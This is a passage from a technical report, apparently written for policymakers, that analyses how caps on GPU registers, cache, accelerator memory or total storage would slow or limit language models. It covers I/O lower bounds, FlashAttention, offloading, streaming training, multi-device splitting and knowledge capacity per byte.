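Spilling may slow a program only modestly. On a GPU, spilled values normally go to a part of accelerator memory, although the caches hold some of them. NVIDIA's *How to Improve CUDA Kernel Performance with Shared Memory Register Spilling* describes a compiler option that sends them to on-chip shared memory first. The option cut the running time of a small test program, written to need too many registers, from 8.35 to 7.71 microseconds, or about 8%. Programs for particle physics typically ran 5 to 10% faster.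 These tests compare two places to put spilled values, so they give only a rough idea of how much a smaller register file would slow a program.

A cap that mentions only registers would also fail to cover tensor memory. On earlier GPUs, the units that multiply matrices built up their results in registers. *MpFA* (2026), a paper on faster attention programs, explains that on data-centre Blackwell chips such as the B200, these units use tensor memory instead. A manufacturer could comply with the cap and still make the tensor memory larger.

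### The least data a matrix multiplication has to move

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, for which computer scientists know almost exactly how the size of the fast memory affects the amount of data moved between fast and slow memory. The theory began in 1981, when Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung described a computation as a game with pebbles. *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited* (Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues, 2019) gives the rules. The computer has a fast memory that holds *S* numbers and a slow memory of unlimited size. A red pebble on a step of the calculation means its result is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player can carry out a step only if all its inputs have red pebbles, and can use at most *S* red pebbles at once. The aim is to finish with as few transfers between the two memories as possible.

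Hong and Kung proved that when a computer multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, the number of transfers has to grow at least in proportion to *n*³/√*S*. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found the exact multiplier for large matrices:

transfers ≥ about 2*n*³/√*S*

For an *m* × *k* matrix times a *k* × *n* matrix, *mnk* replaces *n*³.

The argument divides the calculation into stretches, each with 2*S* loads from slow memory. During one stretch, the processor can use at most 3*S* different numbers: the *S* that were in fast memory at the start and the 2*S* that it loads. Each multiplication uses one number from each input matrix and adds to one number in the result. By a geometric inequality due to Loomis and Whitney, a processor with *a* numbers from the first matrix, *b* from the second and *c* from the result can do at most √(*abc*)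 of these multiplications. With 3*S* numbers, this limit is highest when there are *S* of each, which allows *S*√*S* multiplications. The full calculation has *mnk* multiplications, so it takes at least *mnk*/(*S*√*S*) stretches. At 2*S* loads per stretch, that is at least 2*mnk*/√*S* loads.

The minimum traffic varies inversely with the square root of the fast memory's size, so a cap on that memory raises traffic less than proportionally. Halving the memory raises the minimum traffic by 41%, and cutting the memory to an eighth multiplies the minimum traffic by 2.8.

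Programs get close to this minimum by tiling. They divide the result into square tiles and keep one tile in fast memory until it is finished. If a tile is *t* numbers wide and *t* high, the program loads *t* numbers from a column of the first matrix and *t* from a row of the second, then does *t*² multiplications with them. Larger tiles therefore allow more multiplications per number loaded, and the best tile nearly fills the fast memory. Kwasniewski and colleagues report that their method comes within 0.03% of the minimum for a fast memory of 10 MB, so no other order of the same multiplications can be much better.

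Methods such as Strassen's need fewer multiplications, and the bound in this form doesn't apply to them. In practice they are usually slower.

### Attention in small pieces

Attention could also produce a lot of memory traffic. For a text of 32,000 tokens, comparing every token with every other gives about a billion scores per head. At 2 bytes each, the scores take up about 2 GB, far more than the on-chip memory can hold. A simple program writes them to accelerator memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the full table of scores.

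The obstacle is a step called softmax, which turns scores into weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so it appears to need every score before it can produce any weight. FlashAttention takes the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each token that is doing the comparing, as *AVO* (2026), a paper on searching automatically for faster GPU programs, describes. They are the largest score so far (*M*), the sum so far (*L*) and the mixed values so far (*O*). For a new score *s* with value *v*, the updates are:

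- *M*′ = the larger of *M* and *s*
- *L*′ = *L* × e^(*M* − *M*′) + e^(*s* − *M*′)
- *O*′ = *O* × e^(*M* − *M*′) + *v* × e^(*s* − *M*′)

After the last block, the program divides *O* by *L*. The answer is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding. The program subtracts the largest score only to keep the powers of *e* from growing too large for the computer to represent.

The on-chip memory this takes depends on the size of the blocks, not the length of the text. On a chip with less on-chip memory, the program would use smaller blocks. If it handled half as many tokens at a time, it would have to read the keys and values twice as often.

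The latest attention programs leave little on-chip memory unused. *MpFA* describes a configuration in which two tiles of scores and two tiles of output fill all 256 KB of a block's tensor memory. With two of each, the chip can multiply matrices for one tile while it computes the softmax for the other. If a cap halved the tensor memory, the programmer would have to shrink the tiles or give up this overlap.

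Matrix arithmetic also no longer limits attention on these chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell, spends its time mainly on computing softmax exponentials and moving data in and out of shared memory. A cap on shared-memory speed would therefore slow it immediately.

### Shrinking the cache in simulation

Ma and colleagues simulated an A100 chip cycle by cycle, cutting one on-chip resource at a time to an eighth or making a delay eight times longer. They ran two matrix multiplications typical of language models. The first, for reading a prompt, processes 4,096 tokens together. The second, for writing an answer, processes 128, which could be one token for each of 128 users.

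| What changed | Speed lost when reading the prompt | Speed lost when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-level cache, an eighth of the size | 80% | 3% |
| Second-level cache, eight times the delay | 3% | 80% |
| Second-level cache, an eighth of the bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory, an eighth of the bandwidth | 63% | 17% |
| Accelerator memory, an eighth of the data width | 34% | 51% |

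A chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long to do a calculation. If the uncapped chip needs 2 seconds to read a prompt and 20 seconds to write the answer, the chip with the smaller cache would take about 31 seconds in total, and the chip with the slower cache would take about 102 seconds.

The two phases react differently because they use the cache differently. When the chip reads a prompt, many blocks need the same data, and a large cache lets them share one copy. A small cache often drops the data before the next block needs it, so that block has to fetch it from accelerator memory again. A longer delay does little harm because the blocks have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

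When the chip writes an answer, the weight matrix in this test takes about 100 MB, which is too big even for the full 40 MB cache. The activations take only about 1 MB, so they fit even in a 5 MB cache. Shrinking the cache therefore hardly matters, but a longer wait for data does, because the chip has too little arithmetic to do in the meantime. In further simulations with different numbers of tokens, the cache size began to matter more than the wait somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

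A mild cap might do almost nothing. Ma and colleagues describe a threshold effect when the cache shrinks, in which the first cuts cause much less slowdown than later ones. Two cuts together usually caused less slowdown than multiplying their separate slowdowns would predict, because both created the same bottleneck. One exception was combining a smaller cache with slower accelerator memory, because a smaller cache means more requests go to that memory.

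The researchers also estimated the running time of the main calculations in three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral, and found similar patterns. They used contexts of at most 4,096 tokens, where attention takes up little of the time. It would take up more with a context of 32,000 tokens. Because attention is much less sensitive to cache delay than the other calculations are while the model is writing, the 80% loss would probably be smaller at that length.

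All these results concern speed, which Ma and colleagues count as part of capability. They did not test the quality of the answers, though a smaller or slower cache should not change what a program computes. They also did not vary the size of the register file, so the study does not measure how fewer registers would affect a language model.

### How much of the loss better code could recover

The 80% loss in prompt reading is much larger than the theory requires. The test multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 12,288 matrix, which takes about 206 billion multiplications. At 2 bytes per number, the full 40 MB cache holds 20 million numbers and the reduced 5 MB cache holds 2.5 million. The formula 2*mnk*/√*S* gives minimum traffic of 184 MB for the full cache and about 520 MB for the reduced one.

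The figure for the full cache is too low, because each matrix must cross between the chip and accelerator memory at least once. The two inputs take 34 and 101 MB and the result takes 101 MB, so the minimum is about 235 MB. The cap therefore raises the minimum traffic by a factor of 2.2 in this case.

NVIDIA lists the A100's memory bandwidth as 1,555 GB/s and its arithmetic speed as 312 trillion operations a second. At those rates, moving 235 MB takes 0.15 milliseconds and moving 520 MB takes 0.34. The arithmetic takes 1.32 milliseconds, counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Since a GPU can move data and compute at the same time, an ideal program on the capped chip would still spend most of its time limited by arithmetic, and the smaller cache might not slow it down.

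The simulated program, which used tiles of 128 × 128 numbers, was far from ideal in this sense. If each tile had to fetch all its own data from accelerator memory, the loads would total 6.4 GB and take 4.1 milliseconds, about three times as long as the arithmetic. The cache normally prevents this by letting blocks working on neighbouring tiles share the data they load. The fivefold slowdown suggests that most of this sharing stopped when the cache shrank, and that other delays contributed.

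A better arrangement might restore it. The A100 has 108 compute blocks. If 100 of them worked in step on a square of 10 × 10 tiles, they would load about 640 MB, which would take 0.41 milliseconds. At each step, the cache would need to hold only two narrow strips of the input matrices, about 160 KB in total. The partial results would sit in the registers, which the cap didn't change.

| Case | Data moved | Time |
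|---|---|---|
| Minimum with a 40 MB cache | 235 MB | 0.15 ms |
| Minimum with a 5 MB cache | about 520 MB | 0.34 ms |
| 100 blocks sharing their loads | about 640 MB | 0.41 ms |
| Each tile loading its own data | 6.4 GB | 4.1 ms |
| Arithmetic alone | | 1.32 ms |

*The figures for shared and separate loading leave out the 101 MB for writing the result.*

The gain would be smaller in practice, because blocks don't stay synchronized and a program has only limited control over what a cache keeps. The simulated cap also left each piece of data only 2 possible places in the cache instead of 16, so new data could replace useful data even when the cache had free space elsewhere.

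Ma and colleagues think little improvement is possible, because the programs they used already adapt through tiling and load balancing, and because no software can remove the bottleneck that a cut creates. Work on programs that experts have already tuned gives this view some support. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, reworked FlashAttention-4 for the B200 and gained 7.3% on average over 24 cases. The gain reached 13% in one group of cases, while another group became 1.5% slower.

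But FlashAttention-4 was designed for that chip. A GPU with an eighth of its normal cache is effectively a new chip, and the old choices may be badly wrong for it. Ma and colleagues report that their tile size is close to optimal on various hardware, but they don't report searching for the best program for the 5 MB cache. Given the gap between 0.34 and 4.1 milliseconds, the 80% loss looks more like an estimate for existing software than a lasting limit. Finding a better program would take work. *AVO* describes improving FlashAttention-4 as a job that requires deep hardware expertise and patient debugging, but the paper aims to have AI agents do the searching.

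There is less room for improvement when the chip writes an answer. The writing test has to move about 105 MB, nearly all of it weights, which takes 0.067 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.041. Each weight already crosses from accelerator memory only once, so reordering the work can't reduce the traffic. Reordering could help with a longer cache delay if the program requested data further ahead and the chip could track all the outstanding requests.

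Even with an extreme cap on on-chip memory, the chip could still do the prompt-reading calculation. If it had room for only one number from each of the three matrices, it would have to load two numbers for every multiplication, or about 825 GB in total. Loading them at the A100's full memory bandwidth would take 0.53 seconds, 400 times as long as the arithmetic. A prompt that normally takes one second to read would take nearly seven minutes.

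## If the model no longer fits in accelerator memory

When a cap on accelerator memory leaves too little room for a model, the system can offload the excess weights to host memory or disk. ZeRO-Infinity (2021) used offloading for training, FlexGen (2023) used it to answer large batches of requests on one GPU, and LLM in a Flash (2024) used it to run models with weights read from flash storage. Newer systems offload much larger models.

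### Fetching weights for every token

Before the model starts generating text, the program reserves accelerator memory for the KV cache and for a buffer that can hold a layer or two. It fills the remaining space with layers that stay there and leaves the others in host memory. To generate a token, the GPU goes through the layers in order. When it reaches one that is in host memory, the program copies that layer's weights into the buffer, the GPU does the arithmetic, and a later layer overwrites the buffer. The weights don't have to be copied back, because running the model doesn't change them. Each token requires all the layers, so the program repeats this copying every time.

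With a second buffer, the program can fetch one layer while the GPU works on another. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, gives a formula for the result:

time per token ≈ compute time + bytes fetched / bandwidth − overlap

The bandwidth here is that of the link or disk that delivers the weights. The overlap is the part of the transfer that happens while the GPU is computing.

A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, takes up 35 GB if it has 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. A GPU with 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth can read 35 GB in 35 milliseconds, so it can generate just over 28 tokens a second if all the weights fit. If a cap leaves room for only 20 GB of weights, the other 15 GB must come from host memory for every token. At 32 GB/s, that transfer takes 469 milliseconds, so the model needs about half a second per token and generates about two tokens a second. Overlapping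 the transfer perfectly with the GPU's own reading would save at most 35 milliseconds per token.

| Weights kept in accelerator memory | Fetched per token | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GB | 0 | 35 ms | 28.6 |
| 34 GB | 1 GB | 66 ms | 15 |
| 30 GB | 5 GB | 191 ms | 5.2 |
| 20 GB | 15 GB | 504 ms | 2.0 |
| 10 GB | 25 GB | 816 ms | 1.2 |
| Almost none | 35 GB | 1,129 ms | 0.9 |

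*Calculated without overlap, for a 32 GB/s link.*

Most of the speed is lost early. Moving a single gigabyte of weights out of accelerator memory nearly halves the speed, while going from 20 GB to 10 GB in accelerator memory reduces it by only another 40% or so. Even with almost no weights in accelerator memory, the model still writes nearly one token a second. Once a cap is well below the size of the model, tightening it further has less and less effect, unless the cap also covers host memory or the link.

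Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026) report a similar case in *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*. They ran OPT-30B, a dense model that takes over 60 GiB at 16 bits, on a consumer GPU with 32 GiB. With a widely used offloading program, transfers took about 98% of the time spent generating the answer.

They recovered much of that time by giving some layers to the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU. The GPU computes a layer over 100 times faster, but when the model writes one token at a time, the CPU can finish a layer that is already in host memory before the link can deliver it to the GPU. So the CPU computed some layers while others were being transferred to the GPU. This hid 99.6% of the transfers behind computation and made the model 3.5 times faster than the common program, with no compression. It worked badly for Llama 2 70B, which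 put so much pressure on the 128 GiB of host memory that transfer times became erratic and almost none of the waiting was hidden.

A machine can also run a model without usable accelerator memory. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Capacity over TFLOPS*, ran a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on the CPUs of two consumer machines whose GPUs were too small to hold it. One machine generated 2.36 tokens a second and the other 0.62. They didn't test the quality of the answers.

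### A 748-billion-parameter model on a laptop

Mixture-of-experts models lose less speed. Each layer contains many "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The program has to fetch only the chosen experts that aren't already in memory.

In October 2026 Li used this to run the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, which the laptop's CPU and GPU share. The model has 748.5 billion parameters, including 197 billion in learned lookup tables. Li compressed the experts to between 2 and 4 bits per weight, and the converted model takes up 338 GiB on the laptop's internal solid-state drive.

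About 7.6 GiB of weights stay in memory, mostly those that every token needs, such as the attention and routing weights. Another 4.5 GiB holds recently used experts. Each of the 40 layers has 384 experts and uses six per token, so a token needs 240 of the 15,360 experts, or about 3.3 GiB out of 208 GiB. Some of those 240 were still in memory from earlier tokens, so in Li's speed tests the laptop read only about 2 GiB per token from the SSD. With a dense model of the same size, it would have had to read more than 300 GiB per token.

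| Request | Prompt length | Wait for first token | Tokens per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in English | 22 tokens | 65.0 s | 0.21 |
| Python code | 27 tokens | 26.6 s | 0.25 |
| Explanation in Chinese | 25 tokens | 28.2 s | 0.72 |
| Finding a code in a text | 971 tokens | 145.1 s | answer too short to measure |
| Finding a code in a longer text | 3,764 tokens | 309.0 s | answer too short to measure |

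If these speeds held, a 32,000-token answer would take 12 to 42 hours. The differences between the first three rows probably have little to do with language, because other programs were running and the laptop's state changed between requests.

Long prompts are slow because their tokens need many different experts. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (An, Li and Du, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of *b* tokens needs a particular expert as 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵇ, where *q* is the chance for a single token. If the router in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used all experts equally often, *q* would be 6/384, or 1 in 64, and the chance for 100 tokens would be 79%. With 3,764 tokens, the laptop has to read nearly every expert in the model before it can start to answer.

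A layer's router can't choose experts until the previous layer has finished, so the laptop mostly alternates between reading and computing. Li predicted the next layer's experts and fetched them early, which raised the speed from 0.92 to 1.11 tokens a second in a controlled comparison. The laptop read 5.4% more data because some predictions were wrong, but the model wrote the same tokens.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the model fits into 24 GB. The largest footprint Li recorded for the program was 16.73 GiB, but other programs were open, and the operating system moved more and more data from memory to the SSD as the tests went on.

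A bigger gap is that Li didn't measure how much quality the model lost through quantization, and the other tests don't show it. In an earlier check, the compressed model and an online version chose the same next token 87% of the time, but the online version was an older release, so the disagreements could come from either the compression or the update. The laptop version found the hidden code in both long texts, but this is an easy task for a modern model.

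### Scores with most of the weights offloaded

Yang and Armour tested capability more directly in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026). Their tests included two mixture-of-experts models with 8-bit weights running on a GH200. The GH200 joins a GPU with 96 GB of accelerator memory to a CPU with 480 GB of host memory over an unusually fast link. The smaller model, with 122 billion parameters, had 68 of its 118 GiB (57%) in host memory. The larger, with 397 billion, had 344 of its 378 GiB (91%) there.

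Neither model fits into the GH200's accelerator memory, so Yang and Armour couldn't time the same model with and without offloading there. They estimated the speed without offloading from seven smaller models that fit. Compared with the trend in those models, the offloaded models took 7 to 19 times as long, reached 4 to 22% of the throughput and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. The results were similar when they chose other models for the comparison.

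Energy use rose less than running time because the GPU drew less power while it waited, 200 to 250 watts instead of 290 to 700. These energy figures cover only the GPU and its own memory. The CPU and host memory use a larger share of the total with offloading, so the full increase in energy use is somewhat higher.

Mixture-of-experts models probably slowed down this much on such a fast link because the system was answering between 14 and 131 requests at once. Yang and Armour estimate that these requests together needed 27 to 97% of the experts at each step. The saving that made Li's laptop usable mostly disappears when a server handles many users at once.

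The researchers also ran both models on a server with eight H100 GPUs, which had room for all the weights, so they could compare each model's accuracy there with its accuracy when the weights didn't fit in accelerator memory. The scores differed by at most 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They differed by up to 6 points on the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model tried these 30 problems four times, so 6 points is about seven answers out of 120, a difference that chance could easily explain.

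This is expected because an offloaded model does the same arithmetic with the same weights. Scores also changed slightly without offloading, by a median of 0.4 to 0.7 points, when Yang and Armour ran the same models on different hardware. Their tests limited the length of an answer but not the time it took, so they measured capability in the sense used here. A test with a deadline would have given very different results.

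### Training with the model in host memory

Training seems much harder to fit under a cap, because the system must store gradients, optimizer states and many activations as well as the weights. Two techniques keep most of this data out of accelerator memory.

The first is to recompute activations. The system can save only the output of, say, every fourth layer instead of keeping all the activations for the backward pass. When the backward pass reaches a group of four layers, the system runs them forward again from the saved output before the group and uses the recomputed activations to compute the gradients. It then deletes those activations and moves on to the previous group. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to the total.

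The second technique is to stream the layers. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps all the weights, gradients and optimizer states in host memory. During the forward pass, the GPU applies one layer to the whole batch of text and then discards it, while the next layer loads into a second buffer. In the backward pass, the GPU loads each layer twice, first to recompute activations and then to compute gradients, which it sends straight back to host memory. The CPU then updates the weights.

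Streaming slows training far less than it slows writing answers, because each time a layer is copied to the GPU, it is used for a whole batch. In one test on a GH200, a 7-billion-parameter model processed 162,700 tokens in a 27-second step. At 16 bits, its weights take about 14 GB. Sending them to the GPU three times and returning the same amount of gradients moves 56 GB, which even an ordinary 26 GB/s link could carry in about two seconds. The GPU can therefore do useful work for nearly all of the step. Without the second buffer, training was 31% slower.

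In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters on a single H200 GPU, which has 141 GB of accelerator memory, in a machine with 1.5 TB of host memory. They checked the quality of the training only for smaller models. After training on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.99% of the test problems correctly, compared with 88.91% for ordinary training on the GPU. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.52%, compared with 92.41% and 92.36% for two older offloading systems. Since streaming doesn't change the calculation, there is no obvious reason for the 120-billion-parameter model to do worse.

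The amount of accelerator memory this takes depends on the size of the widest layer and the batch, not on the number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues deepened a model from 28 layers to 180, it grew from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, but the GPU allocation they list stayed at 3.83 GB. Speed fell by 20%. Making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to 53.62 GB. A tight cap would therefore affect models with very wide layers first, although a program could also split a layer's matrices into tiles and stream those.

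Host memory then becomes the limit. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026), an earlier account of essentially the same system, puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs at least 1.2 TB, and one with 300 billion needs 3.6 TB. The 120-billion-parameter model needs 1.44 TB, which nearly fills the 1.5 TB machine. Many systems also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, which would bring the total to 1.92 TB.

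If the cap covers host memory too, the optimizer states can go to disk, but training becomes much slower. *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) timed the training of a 20-billion-parameter model on a server with several GPUs. A step took 0.4 seconds with everything in accelerator memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer states in host memory and 67 seconds with them on an SSD.

Better scheduling recovers some of the lost speed. Training systems often divide a batch into smaller groups of texts and run each group through the whole model, so they reload every layer for each group. *GreedySnake* (Yin and Qian, 2025) instead runs all the groups through one layer before loading the next. With this and other changes, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model on a single A100 2.53 times as fast as ZeRO-Infinity.

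### How far one GPU is from frontier training

A model that fits into one machine can still be impractical to train there from scratch. MegaTrain sustained about 250 trillion operations a second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one GPU would need about 1,300 years to do the amount of computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 implies about 8,400 years, and newer models would probably take longer.

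Even a much weaker model would take decades to train on one GPU. Maurya and colleagues cite a 2023 training run for Meta's LLaMA that used 2,048 A100 GPUs for about 21 days, equivalent to almost 118 years on one A100.

These training times are long because a single GPU computes too slowly, not because it lacks memory. A GPU that could hold the whole model and work four times as fast would still need over 300 years to train V4-Pro. Frontier developers finish in months because they use thousands of GPUs together, so a cap on how many they can connect would matter far more than a cap on the memory of each one.

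Fine-tuning takes much less time because it uses much less text. The mathematics training described above used about 276,500 problems and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 89%. If each problem and its solution took 300 tokens, one pass would last about four hours on a GH200. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model of this size on an RTX 3090, an older consumer GPU with 24 GB, at 768 tokens a second. At that speed, the same pass would take about 30 hours. A cap of 24 GB per GPU would therefore do little to stop people from adding skills to a small model they already have.

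### Splitting a model across several devices

An operator with several devices may not need offloading, because each device can hold a different part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, the first device holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and each passes its activations to the next device. In tensor parallelism, every device holds a slice of each layer. The devices work on the same layer simultaneously and combine their results, which is faster for a single answer but takes more communication. In a mixture-of-experts model, each device can also hold some of the experts and receive only the tokens routed to them.

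Adding a second device with room for 20 GB returns the 35 GB model to its uncapped speed of about 28 tokens a second. With half the layers on each device, a transfer of 16 KB per token replaces one of 15 GB, because a typical model of this size passes only 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each from one layer to the next. Tensor parallelism could make the model faster still because both devices read their weights at the same time.

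A much lower cap changes this only a little. Twenty devices with just over 2 GB each could hold the model, with a little space left for the cache. Every token would then involve 20 hand-overs, counting the return to the first device. If each hand-over takes 10 microseconds, as it might on a good local network, they add 0.2 milliseconds to the 35 that each token already takes. Over the internet, at 50 milliseconds each, they would add a second. How well a per-device cap works therefore depends heavily on the connections between the devices.

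Splitting a model across GPUs barely affects its answers either. Yang and Armour ran the same models on single GPUs with 96 GB and on a pair of older GPUs with 48 GB each, and the scores were almost the same. The pair used about twice as much energy as one of the newer GPUs, but much of the difference is probably due to the pair's age.

For very large models, small devices may still be too slow to serve people waiting for answers. In simulations, An and colleagues looked for the smallest number of GPUs that could serve four chat users, starting each answer within five seconds and then averaging at most a tenth of a second per token. Qwen3-235B, with 16-bit weights, needed four GPUs with 141 GiB of memory each or 32 with 24 GiB each. For the larger models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, 16 of the big GPUs were enough, but even 100 of the small ones missed the target.

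Memory size only partly explains the result, because the simulated links between the small GPUs were also almost 40 times slower. The result reverses without the speed target. A single 24 GiB GPU with offloading could then complete four short jobs with Kimi K2 within an hour.

Training can combine splitting with offloading. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, used four H100 GPUs to train a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a machine where MegaTrain ran out of host memory. Their system could train on texts of 512,000 tokens with four consumer GPUs of 24 GB each.

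Anyone drafting a per-device cap would therefore also have to limit how many devices an operator can connect or how fast the connections are, and define accelerator memory carefully. An and colleagues simulated high-bandwidth flash, a planned type of storage that sits next to the GPU and holds 512 GiB per stack. In their simulations, one 24 GiB GPU with a few stacks could run Kimi K2 for a single user, taking up to a fifth of a second per token. The storage also reduced the number of GPUs needed in some cases, but only two of the 14 savings that the researchers rechecked held up under all their alternative assumptions. If the hardware performs as hoped, a cap that counts only conventional accelerator memory would miss up to 2 TiB of storage on each GPU.

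## If all storage is capped: how much capability fits in a given number of bytes

Offloading can't get around a cap that covers all of a machine's storage, including disks, if the machine can't reach outside storage. The weights, the program and the KV cache must then fit under the cap together. If they don't, the operator has to choose a smaller model or store each weight with fewer bits, and extra running time may not make up for the lost capability.

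The number of bytes sets a hard limit on how many facts a system can store. A memory of *n* bytes can be in only 2⁸ⁿ different states, so it can't hold more than 8*n* bits of information. For 512 KiB, that is about 4.2 million bits. If a random table contained twice that much information, no program confined to 512 KiB could answer every question about it correctly, however long it ran. Compression wouldn't help, because random facts have no pattern to exploit.

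Skills have no known limit of this kind. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need more storage than anyone owns, but a program that multiplies such numbers is tiny. Nobody knows how small a program that reasons well could be. Measurements of existing models show how much capability developers have fit into a given size so far, but the minimum size for that capability may be much smaller.

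### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on facts about invented people so that they could count the information exactly. Each person had a random name and attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The attributes alone come to about 47.6 bits per person. They wrote the facts as short biographies in many wordings and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. They then calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the names and attributes as well as it did.

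The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. Each person needs 47.6 bits for the attributes and another 7.3 to pick out the name from 160 million possible ones, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing this information for a million people would take about 27 million parameters. The models could use most of what they had stored. After some extra training on questions about half of the people, they could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half.

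A year later, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from a simpler test. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model's predictions, and counted the saving over the original size as the amount memorized. This amount rose as they added sequences to the training data and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

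The two tests measured different things. Morris and colleagues' models had only random tokens to learn, and every token counted. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, only the names and attributes counted, but the models also had to learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name however it was worded. The random sequences also appeared far more often in training, though Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that more repetition would raise their own figure much. Their figure is probably the better guide for judging a cap, since it measures facts that a model can use.

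Neither figure holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-sequence test to use random labels and found a capacity of only about 0.78 bits per parameter. In all three tests, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Real training data is less tidy, which lowers the useful capacity. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the text described people who appeared too rarely for the models to learn about them, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. A developer can therefore fit more useful knowledge into the same number of bytes by preparing the text better.

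A cap on total storage also limits mixture-of-experts models. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its weights for each token, but its capacity per stored parameter was 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. Such a model takes up 7 GB at 8 bits per weight. If Trazzi and Yampolskiy's "10 Gb" storage limit means 10 gigabytes, the model would fit, even though the limit was meant to keep that knowledge out. If it means 1.25 GB, a model within the limit could hold about 2.5 billion bits. However, the 14 billion figure is a rough guess, and no ordinary training run would store knowledge so efficiently.

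### What quantization costs

A cap in bytes makes quantization attractive, since halving the bits per weight doubles the number of parameters that fit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much capability each parameter loses. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized models they had trained with 16-bit weights.

| Bits per weight | Knowledge per parameter | Knowledge per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
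| 8 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0.7 bits | 1.4 bits |

*The last column is calculated from the other two.*

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 lost no knowledge, so it doubled the knowledge that fits under a cap. Going from 8 to 4 bits doubled the number of parameters again, but each one held so much less that total knowledge fell by 30%. Of the three, 8 bits was best for storing facts.

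This probably overstates the loss from 4-bit weights today. The models had little spare capacity to absorb rounding errors, and the researchers tried only one quantization program. They suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantization during training. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights already at about 4 bits. Its 117 billion parameters take 63 GB.

Reasoning seems to degrade less at 4 bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. They found almost no loss with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights alone, but a real risk of lower accuracy with fewer bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that 4-bit weights typically lower scores by 1 to 3 points on an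 index where the best laptop models score in the mid-40s. This is an experienced user's estimate, not an experimental result.

Below 4 bits, developers usually mix precisions. One popular version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, stores most of the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. It takes up 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per parameter. According to the Hugging Face article, the loss should be somewhat larger than at 4 bits, but the article contains no measurement of it.

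None of these studies tested knowledge and reasoning in the same quantized models, so the contrast between their results is suggestive at best. It does fit the counting argument, because a model full of unrelated facts has no spare bits to lose, while a model may keep a skill despite some rounding of its weights.

### The same skill in fewer bytes

A cap written today would also apply to models that developers train in three years' time, and those will do more with each byte. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly this changes. They defined a model's "capability density" as:

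density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model actually has

A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

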